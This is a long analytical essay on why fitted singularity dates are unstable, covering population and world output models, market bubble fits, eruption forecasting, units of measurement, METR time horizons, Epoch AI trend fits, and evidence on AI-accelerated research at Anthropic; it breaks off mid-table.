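| Population data end in | Fitted date | Years left at the end of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
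| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999, with one extra point | 2062 | 62 |

Over 30 years, the singularity date fitted to world population data moved 28 years later, so the singularity came only two years closer. Adding a single estimate, that population would reach six billion in October 1999, moved the date by six years. If growth were heading toward a true singularity, the fitted date would stay the same as data accumulated. When growth has stopped accelerating, fitting a hyperbola gives a date that recedes as fast as time passes.

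The published range of 2052 ± 10 covers the dates from the different versions of the data set, except 2034, which was excluded as discrepant. It shows how much the fitted date changes when a few data points are added or removed. It isn't a confidence interval, because the versions share nearly all their data and any error in the form of the curve affects all of them.

Fits to the Dow Jones index, with about 2,500 monthly values, did not determine the critical date any more precisely. The best three fits put it at 2053, 2046 and 2067. The first two differed in error by less than 0.01%, and the third was 0.3% worse. Johansen and Sornette chose the 2053 fit, which had the smallest error and, they argued, the most plausible values for its other parameters.

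They did not expect anything to become infinite, and read a singularity in a fitted curve as a sign of a coming change of regime, with friction and limited resources limiting growth before the curve diverges. They took the slowdown in population growth since about 1970 as a sign that this transition had begun. That is a sensible way to read a singularity, but it makes the date very hard to test, because they counted a slowdown 80 years early as support for it, and continued acceleration would have supported it too.

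Roodman's model deals with random shocks more carefully. It describes gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, by the equation

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shocks,

where y is output, s sets the strength of the feedback and δ allows for steady decay or growth from outside. If B is positive, growth speeds up as output rises. The exponent B is 1/q in the notation used here. Because shocks enter at every moment and carry forward, the model produces a whole range of possible histories, and a plague or a lucky invention can shift everything after it.

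Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so q is about 1.8. The estimate is eleven standard errors from zero, whereas the curvature in the two-year example was less than one standard error from zero. The acceleration is clear because output grew more than 40,000-fold over the period and its growth rate also rose greatly. The model's median date for the explosion is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the probability under the model that no explosion ever happens is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

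No one should believe that last number, and Roodman doesn't. It is the probability if the model is exactly right. Changing the data has a larger effect than the standard error suggests:

| Data used | Median explosion date |
|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE, one value per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| The same, ending in 2000, with another economist's estimates of output | 2022 |
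| World output from 1 million BCE, one value per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, yearly values after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

One fitted singularity date has already passed. Extending the data in Roodman's fit from 2000 to 2019 makes the predicted explosion 16 years later, so the date receded almost as fast as time passed. The ancient figures are the least certain, but they matter less. When Roodman shifted them all up or down by their full margin of error, the date stayed between 2043 and 2050. For output per person, however, the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BCE.

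Recent growth explains why the date keeps moving. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, or about 3.6% a year. With q at 1.8, the formula T = q/g would put the singularity 50 years after 2019, in the late 2060s. For it to arrive by 2047, growth in 2019 would have had to be over 6%. The model projects from the level of output without using its recent growth rate, so it predicts that growth will jump back up. Roodman's own check shows that growth has fallen increasingly short of the model's predictions since 1960.

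Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory implies, with artificial intelligence and environmental collapse as two possible reasons. That conclusion is based on the long record of acceleration, which is solid, but the 2047 date depends on assuming that the last sixty years were a temporary lapse in that acceleration.

### Market bubbles

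Financial bubbles provide a harder test, because they have plenty of daily prices and end on known dates. Sornette and others model a bubble as a hyperbolic rise with oscillations that get faster as the end approaches. *Financial bubbles* (2014) describes the seven parameters of this log-periodic model, including the critical time, when the regime is most likely to change. In the usual version, the price's growth rate becomes infinite at that time, but the price itself stays finite.

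In *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010) examined why fits of this model are so unstable. They borrowed the term "sloppy" from research on models with many parameters, where it describes a model in which some combinations of parameters strongly affect the fit and others barely do. They measured this by calculating how quickly the squared error rises as the parameters move away from the best fit in different directions.

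In a fit to 834 days of Hong Kong stock market data from before the 1987 crash, the error rose more than a billion times faster in the steepest direction in parameter space than in the flattest. In fits to the logarithm of the price, the flattest direction was almost purely a change in the critical time. The data therefore constrained the critical time, which investors most want to know, less than any other parameter. Changes in the timing of the oscillations could compensate for a change in the critical time, much as a change in q does for a plain hyperbola.

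Brée and colleagues then tested the method under ideal conditions. They generated 1,000 artificial price series from the model itself, with noise like that of the 1987 data, and fitted the model to each. The average fitted date settled on the correct one about 60 trading days before the crash. But an investor sees only one series, and for a single series the standard deviation of the fitted date was about half the time remaining. With 60 days to go, the 95% interval would run from the day of the forecast to about 120 days later. They chose the 1987 crash because the model fitted it better than other crashes, so real forecasts should be less accurate.

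They also criticised the common practice of refitting the model over slightly different periods and reporting the spread of the resulting singularity dates as an interval. The dates vary because changing the date barely affects how well the model fits, and their spread need not match the real uncertainty. Johansen and Sornette's range for the population singularity, published nine years earlier, came from the same kind of refitting.

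*Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, which defends the model, agrees that estimates of the critical time are very sensitive to noise and to how far the data are from that time. It argues that the oscillations help because each one marks a stage in the approach and the fit can align with them. Brée and colleagues found slightly worse precision when they left the oscillations out. But the oscillations help only if they are real, and a fit with several extra parameters will also find patterns in noise.

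Fitted singularity dates are unstable partly because the search for the best fit can stop at the wrong one. *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2011) attributes this to the error's many separate low points, and rewrites the formula so that the search has three hard-to-fit parameters instead of four. This makes the best fit easier to find, but that fit still won't be much better than other fits if the data don't distinguish them.

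The limits set on the search can also affect the fitted date, and an estimate at the edge of the allowed range partly reflects where the analyst set that edge. *Are Bitcoin Bubbles Predictable?* (2018) rescaled time so that each bubble peaked at 1, and the fitted date lay close to 1.01, the earliest date allowed. That is nearly correct, but the data ran almost to the peak, and the paper used those fits to compare models rather than to make predictions.

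### Eruptions and breaking materials

Singularity dates have been most useful in forecasting landslides, volcanic eruptions and the failure of materials under stress. Before many of these events, small earthquakes or ground movements become more and more frequent. The failure forecast method, which researchers developed for landslides and volcanoes in the 1980s, treats their rate R as a quantity that obeys the hyperbolic growth law:

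dR/dt = kR^α.

The exponent α is often close to 2, which corresponds to q = 1. In that case 1/R falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the time of failure, so a forecaster can estimate that time by extending the line to zero. For example, if a volcano goes from 10 small earthquakes a day to 20 a day over eight days, 1/R drops from 0.10 to 0.05, and the line reaches zero after another eight days.

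The arithmetic and its weaknesses are the same as for time horizons, but the available evidence is different. An error in α changes the date, and forecasts made early are poor.

Laboratories can break many samples of the same rock and measure the exponent α each time. A forecaster with a good estimate of α can then use T = q/g to get a date from only the current rate and its recent growth. Cracks also concentrate stress and make further cracking more likely, which is a physical reason to expect acceleration. For AI time horizons, however, nobody has an independent measurement of q.

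The data also improve as the event approaches. A count of 100 independent earthquakes has a random error of about 10%, and a count of 10,000 about 1%. The final days, when the curve bends most sharply, therefore provide the most data and the most precise data. Physicists who study critical points take great care to measure as close to the point as they can for the same reason. In METR's series, by contrast, the newest models have the least certain horizons. Combining many small signals also helps. Johansen and Sornette note that the total acoustic emission from a material under stress predicts its failure better than a detailed study of individual cracks.

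Above all, forecasters who study volcanoes and rock samples can find out how often they are right. At Mount St. Helens, geologists predicted 13 eruptions between June 1980 and December 1982 from signs such as accelerating earthquakes and ground deformation. They predicted the last seven between three days and three weeks ahead. They could learn from each eruption what to expect from the next. Elsewhere, some accelerations have died away without an eruption, and a forecaster with enough cases can estimate how often that happens.

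There is only one history of AI progress. New benchmarks and models add measurements of it, but they can't show how often an upward bend of a given size has led to an explosion, a steady faster pace or a slowdown.

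## How the choice of unit decides whether growth looks superexponential

Whether a trend bends upward depends partly on its unit of measurement. Suppose a student takes a 60-question quiz every year and gets ten more answers right each time. The prize starts at $1 and doubles with every ten additional correct answers. The student's progress is linear when measured in correct answers but exponential when measured in prize money.

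| Year | Correct answers | Prize | Questions per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 20 | $4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 30 | $8 | 2 |
| 4 | 40 | $16 | 3 |
| 5 | 50 | $32 | 6 |
| 6 | 60 | $64 | infinite |

All three columns describe the same student. Correct answers grow linearly, and the prize grows exponentially. Questions per mistake follow the hyperbola 6/(6 − t), where t is the year, which has a singularity in year 6 because the student gets a perfect score that year.

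An analyst can make any steadily rising series follow any other rising curve by relabeling the vertical axis, without changing the order of the values. A claim that AI capability is growing superexponentially therefore has no content until someone names a unit that has an independent meaning.

Ord gives a real example from chess. Players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. Doubling a player's strength on that measure doubles their odds of beating any given opponent. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, so their progress is linear in Elo and exponential in strength.

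Taking the logarithm of a measure can turn superexponential growth into exponential growth, as it does with a double exponential, but it can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Removing a singularity requires a unit with a maximum value, such as the number of correct answers in the quiz. Ord uses the physics term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that comes only from the choice of measure. An infinite METR horizon could be one, since it would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the suite and would leave other abilities untested.

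A sudden change of pace also shows up whichever smoothly related unit is used. If progress abruptly doubles in speed in one unit, it doubles in the others too, because the conversion between units is the same just before the change and just after it. A gradual bend, however, may disappear when the unit changes.

### Index points and human hours

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems, Ord points out, the ranking wouldn't determine how far apart they are. ECI needs a modelling convention to supply the distances. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, model an AI's score on a benchmark as

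score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the AI's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. Adding the same number to every C and D changes none of the predicted scores, and neither does stretching C and D while shrinking α to match. Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the size of a unit. Epoch AI now does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

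Unlike those two choices, the choice of σ can bend a trend line. With the logistic σ, going from 85% to 95% on a benchmark takes about three times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 60%. With a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the two gains would take equal amounts. Ho and colleagues also tried the straight line, and it did about as well in cross-validation. Epoch AI's statement that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the capability scale therefore depends on the choice of σ, which benchmark scores alone don't determine.

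The frontier rose by 0.55 of the paper's original units a year. Ho and colleagues also fitted a conversion from capability to METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

By this formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 a year, a doubling every four months. The same progress is therefore linear in ECI and exponential in hours. The formula had an R² of 0.85, but Ho and colleagues assumed its exponential form. If the horizon actually rises faster than exponentially with ECI, linear growth in ECI could accompany superexponential growth in hours.

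The choice of unit also matters for effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between.

Hours of human work have a meaning that index points lack, because an employer can say what a two-hour job is worth without knowing anything about AI. But difficulty may not rise evenly with job length, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it does not between 2 and 30 minutes. The length of jobs AI can do may therefore grow at a different rate from its ability. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, ability scores rise roughly in a straight line while horizons grow exponentially.

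### A horizon measured against people

METR's main chart uses a 50% success threshold at every task length, but its own human testers fell short of 50% on long tasks. A curve fitted to the testers' results gives them a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task and about a 3% chance of completing a month-long one. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes defining a model's horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses the human curve. Up to that length, the model is more reliable than the people METR tested.

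In METR's model, the logarithm of the odds of success is β(ln h − ln t), which is a straight line when plotted against ln t. Setting the model's line equal to the human one gives the crossing point:

ln t = (β ln h − β_H ln h_H)/(β − β_H),

where the subscript H marks the human values. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, but its human-relative horizon was about four and a half hours.

The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The author compared an exponential with a three-parameter hyperbola using AIC with the small-sample correction, and reported Akaike weights, which divide the support between the two curves. The hyperbola got a weight of 0.99 for the human-relative horizon. For METR's measure, the two curves nearly tied, with 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola.

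The comparison left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. There were reasons to drop them, since METR had tested a stand-in for GPT-3 and filled in many of GPT-2's results as zeros. But the author warns that the weights are very sensitive to which models are included.

The author relies more on a theoretical argument. The formula divides by β − β_H, so the horizon becomes infinite when the model's slope falls to the human slope and the two lines become parallel. A model that is already better at short tasks would then be better at every length. If slopes approach the human value at a steady pace, the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date.

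This argument gives a reason to expect a singularity, but it doesn't justify the hyperbola in the post. If β − β_H shrinks steadily, ln t follows a hyperbola, so t grows faster than any hyperbola. The author acknowledges that a curve derived from the crossing formula might be an alternative. The slopes are also noisy. Even among OpenAI's models, a straight trend explained only about 30% of their variation. Extending that trend put the catch-up around 2029, while the hyperbola put it on 2 September 2026.

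METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5 arrived when the analysis was mostly finished. The model's human-relative horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The crossing point of 444 billion minutes is so large because the calculation divides by the small difference between two slopes. Each doubling of task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for people. With a slope of 0.41 for Opus 4.5 and the same 50% horizon, the crossing point would have been about a thousand times shorter. At 444 billion minutes, both curves give a success rate of about five in a million. The author also cautions against reading much into the exact figure.

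A flatter curve also isn't purely an improvement, because failing more short tasks can lengthen the horizon, as it can with METR's own measure. The fitted curves give Opus 4.5 a 96% chance of completing a one-minute task, compared with 99% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

METR has played down its human success rates because the testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks. The result depends heavily on how often people can complete such tasks. If better-motivated people could complete half of all 16-hour tasks, the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 would be 36 minutes, slightly shorter than the 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

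The author replies that imperfect human data are still a better guide to human-level performance than a fixed threshold unrelated to what people achieve. The author also argues that the baseline barely affects the catch-up date, which moves to 28 December 2026 if people complete half of 16-hour tasks and to 16 April 2027 if they complete 80%. When a commenter asked for evidence that Claude was already a superhuman coder, the author answered that Claude had caught up only with METR's existing baselines, which well-motivated engineers might beat.

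The first reply is a fair criticism of treating 50% or 80% as the human level. The second is weaker, because all three dates come from fitting the same kind of hyperbola to the same few models. A measure that can give the same model either 36 minutes or 840,000 years is weak evidence about the shape of AI progress. Its singularity is also a coordinate singularity, which marks the date when models overtake a particular group of people. The infinite value doesn't measure how far ahead they are.

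### Which success rate to use

A simple model shows why the threshold might not matter. Suppose a task consists of n steps, every step has to succeed, and each fails independently with probability ε. The chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)^n. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use this model to get the horizon at a success rate p:

n = ln p / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln p / ε.

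With a 1% error rate per step, the 50% horizon is 69 steps and the 80% horizon is 22. Halving the error rate roughly doubles both. If errors fall by a constant percentage each year, the horizons grow exponentially at every threshold.

The relabelling problem appears here too, because the horizon would grow hyperbolically if the error rate instead fell linearly. If the error rate fell from 5% to 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, the 50% horizon would rise from 14 steps to 17, 23, 34 and 69. It would become infinite when the error rate fell one more point, to zero.

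Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses the continuous version, in which an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a human would take. The 80% horizon is then ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about a third, of the 50% horizon. This ratio never changes, so the two trends are parallel on a logarithmic plot.

In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec asks why METR's 50% and 80% trends have matching slopes, when reliable success might seem much harder to improve. Ududec's model lets the chance of success at each step depend on the steps before it. The overall chance of success is e^(−S), where S is the sum of −ln(probability of success) over the steps and grows roughly as a power of the number of steps. If that power is the same for every AI model, the 50% and 80% trends are parallel. METR's curve had missed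 patterns in which AI models did unexpectedly well or badly together. The fitted version of Ududec's model explained these, but similar patterns among tasks remained.

A constant risk doesn't fit METR's data exactly, since it would make 80% horizons about three times shorter than 50% horizons, and Kwa and colleagues found them four to six times shorter. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes later fits of the curve e^(−(t/s)^κ), in which κ below 1 means the risk appears to fall as the task goes on. The fitted κ was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, which makes those models' 80% horizons 3.5 to 6.6 times shorter than their 50% horizons. Ord has since dropped the constant-risk hypothesis.

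A success curve can't show whether the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant risk with a half-life of one hour, and the other half a constant risk with a half-life of ten hours. Extending tasks from nothing to one hour cuts the average success rate by 28%, while extending them from five hours to six cuts it by only 9%. The risk seems to fall because most successes on longer tasks are on the safer kind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that repeated runs of the same tasks are needed to distinguish a falling risk from a mix of safer and riskier tasks.

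In METR's logistic model, the 50% and 80% horizons grow at different rates when the slope β changes. If the 50% horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months while β falls from 1 to 0.6, the 80% horizon rises from 15 minutes to 95 minutes. The doubling time is then four months at 50% and six months at 80%, although both figures come from the same test results.

According to a commenter on the LessWrong post, the 50% horizon was 5.5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-4, 5.2 times for GPT-5 and 10.6 times for Opus 4.5. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, from 137 minutes to 289, but these ratios imply that the 80% horizon barely rose, from 26 minutes to 27.

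If such a divergence continued, models would complete more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on shorter ones. In the extreme case, a model that completed 60% of tasks at every length would have an infinite 50% horizon and no 80% horizon. The 80% horizon couldn't grow faster than the 50% horizon indefinitely, because it can't overtake it.

### When the question is worth asking

Nguyen and Fithian offer a checklist for any unit that ties AI ability to an outside scale such as human time. The tasks should represent real work, and one difficulty number per task and one ability number per AI should describe the results well. The outside scale should have the same objective meaning on every task, be measured accurately, and predict which tasks AIs fail. Equal steps along the scale should also represent equal gains, or the analyst should correct for the difference.

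The time a task takes humans predicts AI failure well on METR's software tasks overall, but less well elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship across many kinds of paid work. A superexponential trend in hours would therefore mean little in those areas.

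The unit should also match what people value. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, so the benefit stops growing at 100% accuracy. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job at a tolerable error rate, and that benefit has no upper limit. For the second engineer, it makes sense to ask whether growth is superexponential, and task length is a reasonable unit. Revenue and the speed-up of programmers' work are alternatives, since it is clear what doubling either one means.

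Analysts should choose the unit and success rate before looking at the trend, then check nearby success rates. If the trend in METR's time horizons bent at both 50% and 80% success, it would be hard to attribute the bend to flatter success curves. ECI can show a change of pace, but whether its trend counts as exponential or superexponential depends on the unit people convert its points into.

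## A continuous bend or a one-off change of slope

Several measures of AI progress sped up between 2024 and 2026. A single trend break and a continuing acceleration can look almost the same on a chart of past data, but they lead to very different forecasts.

### Fitting a line with a break in it

The usual model of a one-off change is two straight lines that meet:

ln h = a + gt + d·max(0, t − τ).

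The slope is g before the break date τ, when the last term is zero, and g + d after it. If the analyst knows τ in advance, ordinary least squares gives the other three parameters. Otherwise the analyst repeats the fit for every plausible date and keeps the date that gives the smallest squared error. Some versions also allow a jump at τ, so the two lines need not meet.

Searching for the date of a break makes false breaks more common. Suppose the true trend is straight. If the analyst tests a single date chosen beforehand, noise will produce a "significant" change of slope 5% of the time. If the analyst tries every date in the middle 70% of a long record, the false-alarm rate can be as high as 19%. To bring it back to 5%, the analyst has to require a slope change of more than about 2.5 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

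In an earlier example, horizons doubled every seven months for two years and then every four months for two years, with 24 models and a typical scatter of 0.5 in ln h. The estimated change of slope in that record would be about 2.5 standard errors on average. That is convincing if the analyst had a reason to test that date, but borderline if they found the date by searching.

The estimated date of a break in the middle of the record would also have a standard error of about 4σ/(d√n), or five and a half months here, so the 95% interval would extend 11 months in each direction. A product launch close to the fitted date is therefore weak evidence about what caused the break.

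### One smooth curve across a break

A quadratic fitted to this record bends upward. If the slope changes by d halfway through a record of L years, the fitted curvature is about 1.9 × d/L. The quadratic accounts for 94% of the squared departures of the broken line from its best straight line. The two curves typically differ by 6% over the four years, and METR would need about 240 models to tell them apart at two standard errors.

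A significant bend shows that growth was faster later in the record than earlier, but not that it is still accelerating. To claim continuing acceleration, an analyst has to compare the smooth curve with a line that changes slope once, as well as with a straight line.

The table continues the example from a horizon of 40 hours. The quadratic starts slightly higher because it doesn't pass exactly through the end of the broken line.

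| What happens next | End of data | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth returns to one doubling every seven months | 40 h | 131 h | 431 h |
| Growth stays at one doubling every four months | 40 h | 320 h | 2,560 h |
| Growth follows the fitted quadratic | 45 h | 651 h | 14,400 h |

After two years, the quadratic is 5.6 times higher than the line with a lasting break and more than 30 times higher than the line that returns to its old slope.

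### METR's doubling times by period

When METR introduced its Time Horizon 1.1 suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for three starting dates. The last column of the table shows the new suite's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 5 hours 20 minutes, projected a year ahead at each doubling time.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Implied horizon, November 2026 |
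|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 19 h |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 37 h |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 h |

The new suite's figure for the whole period uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The case for a speed-up since 2023 became much stronger when METR changed the tasks. On the old suite, the intervals for the long-run pace and the recent pace mostly overlap. On the new suite, the upper end of the recent interval is 161 days, just below the old long-run interval. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which matter most for the newest models.

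The periods in the table overlap, which hides part of the difference between them. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, horizons went from two seconds to about three and a half minutes, doubling about every 220 days. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, they doubled about every 150 days. Either continuous acceleration or a single break could make doubling times shorten as they do in the table, from 196 to 131 to 89 days, because each later start date leaves out more of the slow period.

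The best models of November 2026 have horizons of about 40 hours, close to the 37 hours implied by the pace since 2023. The long-run pace implies half as much, and the pace since 2024 implies more than twice as much. This is a rough test and mild evidence, given the errors in the newest horizons, but the result fits a lasting change of slope at least as well as a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

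### Reinforcement learning from a low base

If the speed-up came from raising reinforcement learning towards the scale of pretraining, it should end once the catch-up is complete.

Suppose a company uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while reinforcement learning compute grows fortyfold. The two are equal after two years. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute, or fourfold a year. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same amount to ln h, the amount it adds each year then falls by more than 60%.

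On a chart, this would appear as a sudden increase in slope followed by a sudden decrease. An analyst who fitted an accelerating curve between the two changes would be extrapolating a catch-up that was about to end. *METR Time Horizons* gives this explanation and predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027.

Slower growth hasn't yet returned in METR's series, where the best horizon grew about eightfold in the year to November 2026. The explanation could still be right if the catch-up took longer than expected. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread, suggests that reinforcement learning already uses so much of training compute that its share may be impossible to double again. If so, growth should slow fairly soon. If it doesn't slow in 2027, something else must be sustaining the pace.

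### Epoch AI's four measures

Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, one was a line with an optional break, and five were smooth curves that could bend only upward. The eighth, which Epoch AI called the reasoning split, used one line for reasoning models and another for the rest.

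Epoch AI scored the curves on how well they forecast. It fitted them to early models, predicted the capabilities of models released in the next six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. It did this with four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the main releases from three companies, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

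The reasoning split did best overall on the three measures other than WeirdML. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But on each measure separately, several accelerating curves predicted about as well. The tests are good evidence against one straight line since 2023, but they don't show whether progress changed pace once or has been accelerating continuously.

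The split also relies on hindsight, because a forecaster could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before any existed. When those models appeared, developers were also doing more reinforcement learning and letting models use more compute on each answer, so the split can't identify which of these changes mattered.

One of the accelerating curves was a hyperbola, but Epoch AI fitted it to the logarithm of the time horizon. That makes the horizon itself rise far more steeply near the singularity than C/(t_s − t)^q does. The curve's score is therefore weak evidence for or against ordinary hyperbolic growth.

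On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If that explains why WeirdML showed no speed-up, the speed-up elsewhere may be limited to the skills that developers trained most heavily. The three measures that sped up cover mainly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. But the WeirdML index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could also have missed a real break.

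A separate Epoch AI analysis found that ECI's frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also reports that growth in METR's horizons sped up by only 40%, with the break in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, between the two dates, in September 2024. Fitted break dates are imprecise, so both breaks could have a common cause, but their timing is only weak evidence of one.

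### METR's review of Anthropic

A later speed-up at Anthropic has attracted more attention because AI may have caused it by helping with research. METR staff spent 11 weeks there and published their findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main public evidence is the company's AECI scores.

METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9.

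Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. These assumptions can stretch one part of the scale relative to another, which changes METR's ratio because the ratio compares the whole periods before and after the break.

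The estimate also depends on whose models it includes. With models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

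In Anthropic's April analysis, the estimated change in slope depended heavily on the break date. With a break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The later break left only two months in which to measure the new slope, and one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, largely determined that slope.

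METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. EconoTimes adds that METR had no decisive evidence of AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about that role.

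Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The evaluators had seen internal measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, but even they could interpret much of the redacted material in several plausible ways. Their judgement still deserves some weight because they saw far more than the public has. It is much weaker support for a particular curve, since a constant contribution from AI would make the trend a steeper straight line, and only a growing contribution would keep bending the trend upward.

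### One speed-up per company

nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's break in late 2025 may be the reasoning speed-up of 2024 arriving late. After OpenAI's own speed-up in 2024, its models pulled ahead and became most of the industry frontier, so a change at one company looked like a change across the whole industry. Anthropic's models took over the frontier in turn after its break.

nostalgebraist points out that each company doubled its pace only once, so the frontier is not moving about four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if the industry had sped up twice. On this view, anyone who attributes Anthropic's break to AI doing research needs to explain why OpenAI had a similar one in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it.

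METR's lower ratio for all developers fits this reading. Because the comparison period began in March 2024, it already included most of OpenAI's faster growth, so adding OpenAI's models should reduce the apparent speed-up since October 2025. This reading could be right even if faster growth in total training compute is ruled out, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without speeding up growth in the total.

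The timing is harder to explain, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. nostalgebraist's account therefore holds only if Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning well after first using it for reasoning. Anthropic could confirm or refute this by publishing how much compute it used for reinforcement learning each quarter.

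### A jump at Mythos

Part of Anthropic's gain may have come in a single step. Mythos was a new family of models larger than Opus, which had been the company's largest. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier AECI trend, or about five months ahead at the old pace. Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above that trend. A lasting speed-up across all of Anthropic's research should have raised Opus 4.7 more.

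A jump alone no longer fits the data. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change of slope, but says that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule out that reading. Including the latest unreleased model raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. With Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized line, left out, the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. Moving the change of slope to ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow for the time researchers would need to benefit from it, gave 1.69 times. These refits describe the points well, but with so few models and such large errors they can't establish that the jump was real. dprkay also lists the possibility that the whole pattern is noise that happens to match what people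 expected.

Another of dprkay's lines shows why recent slopes make poor forecasts. Excluding Mythos, recent models gained 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line above them. If both trends continued, the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. Opus models may be catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, in which case their steep slope is temporary.

dprkay's own view is that progress in much of 2026 was about 1.5 times as fast as before and has only recently reached twice the old pace. Several straight segments, each steeper than the last, would amount to superexponential growth. The AECI data allow that reading, but they allow one break just as easily.

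### Data that would separate the readings

The next year of scores should rule out some of these possibilities. The table assumes an old pace of 15 AECI points a year, close to Anthropic's figure, and a jump sized so that every possibility gives the same gain over the year to October 2026.

| Reading | Gain to October 2026 | Gain in the following year |
|---|---|---|
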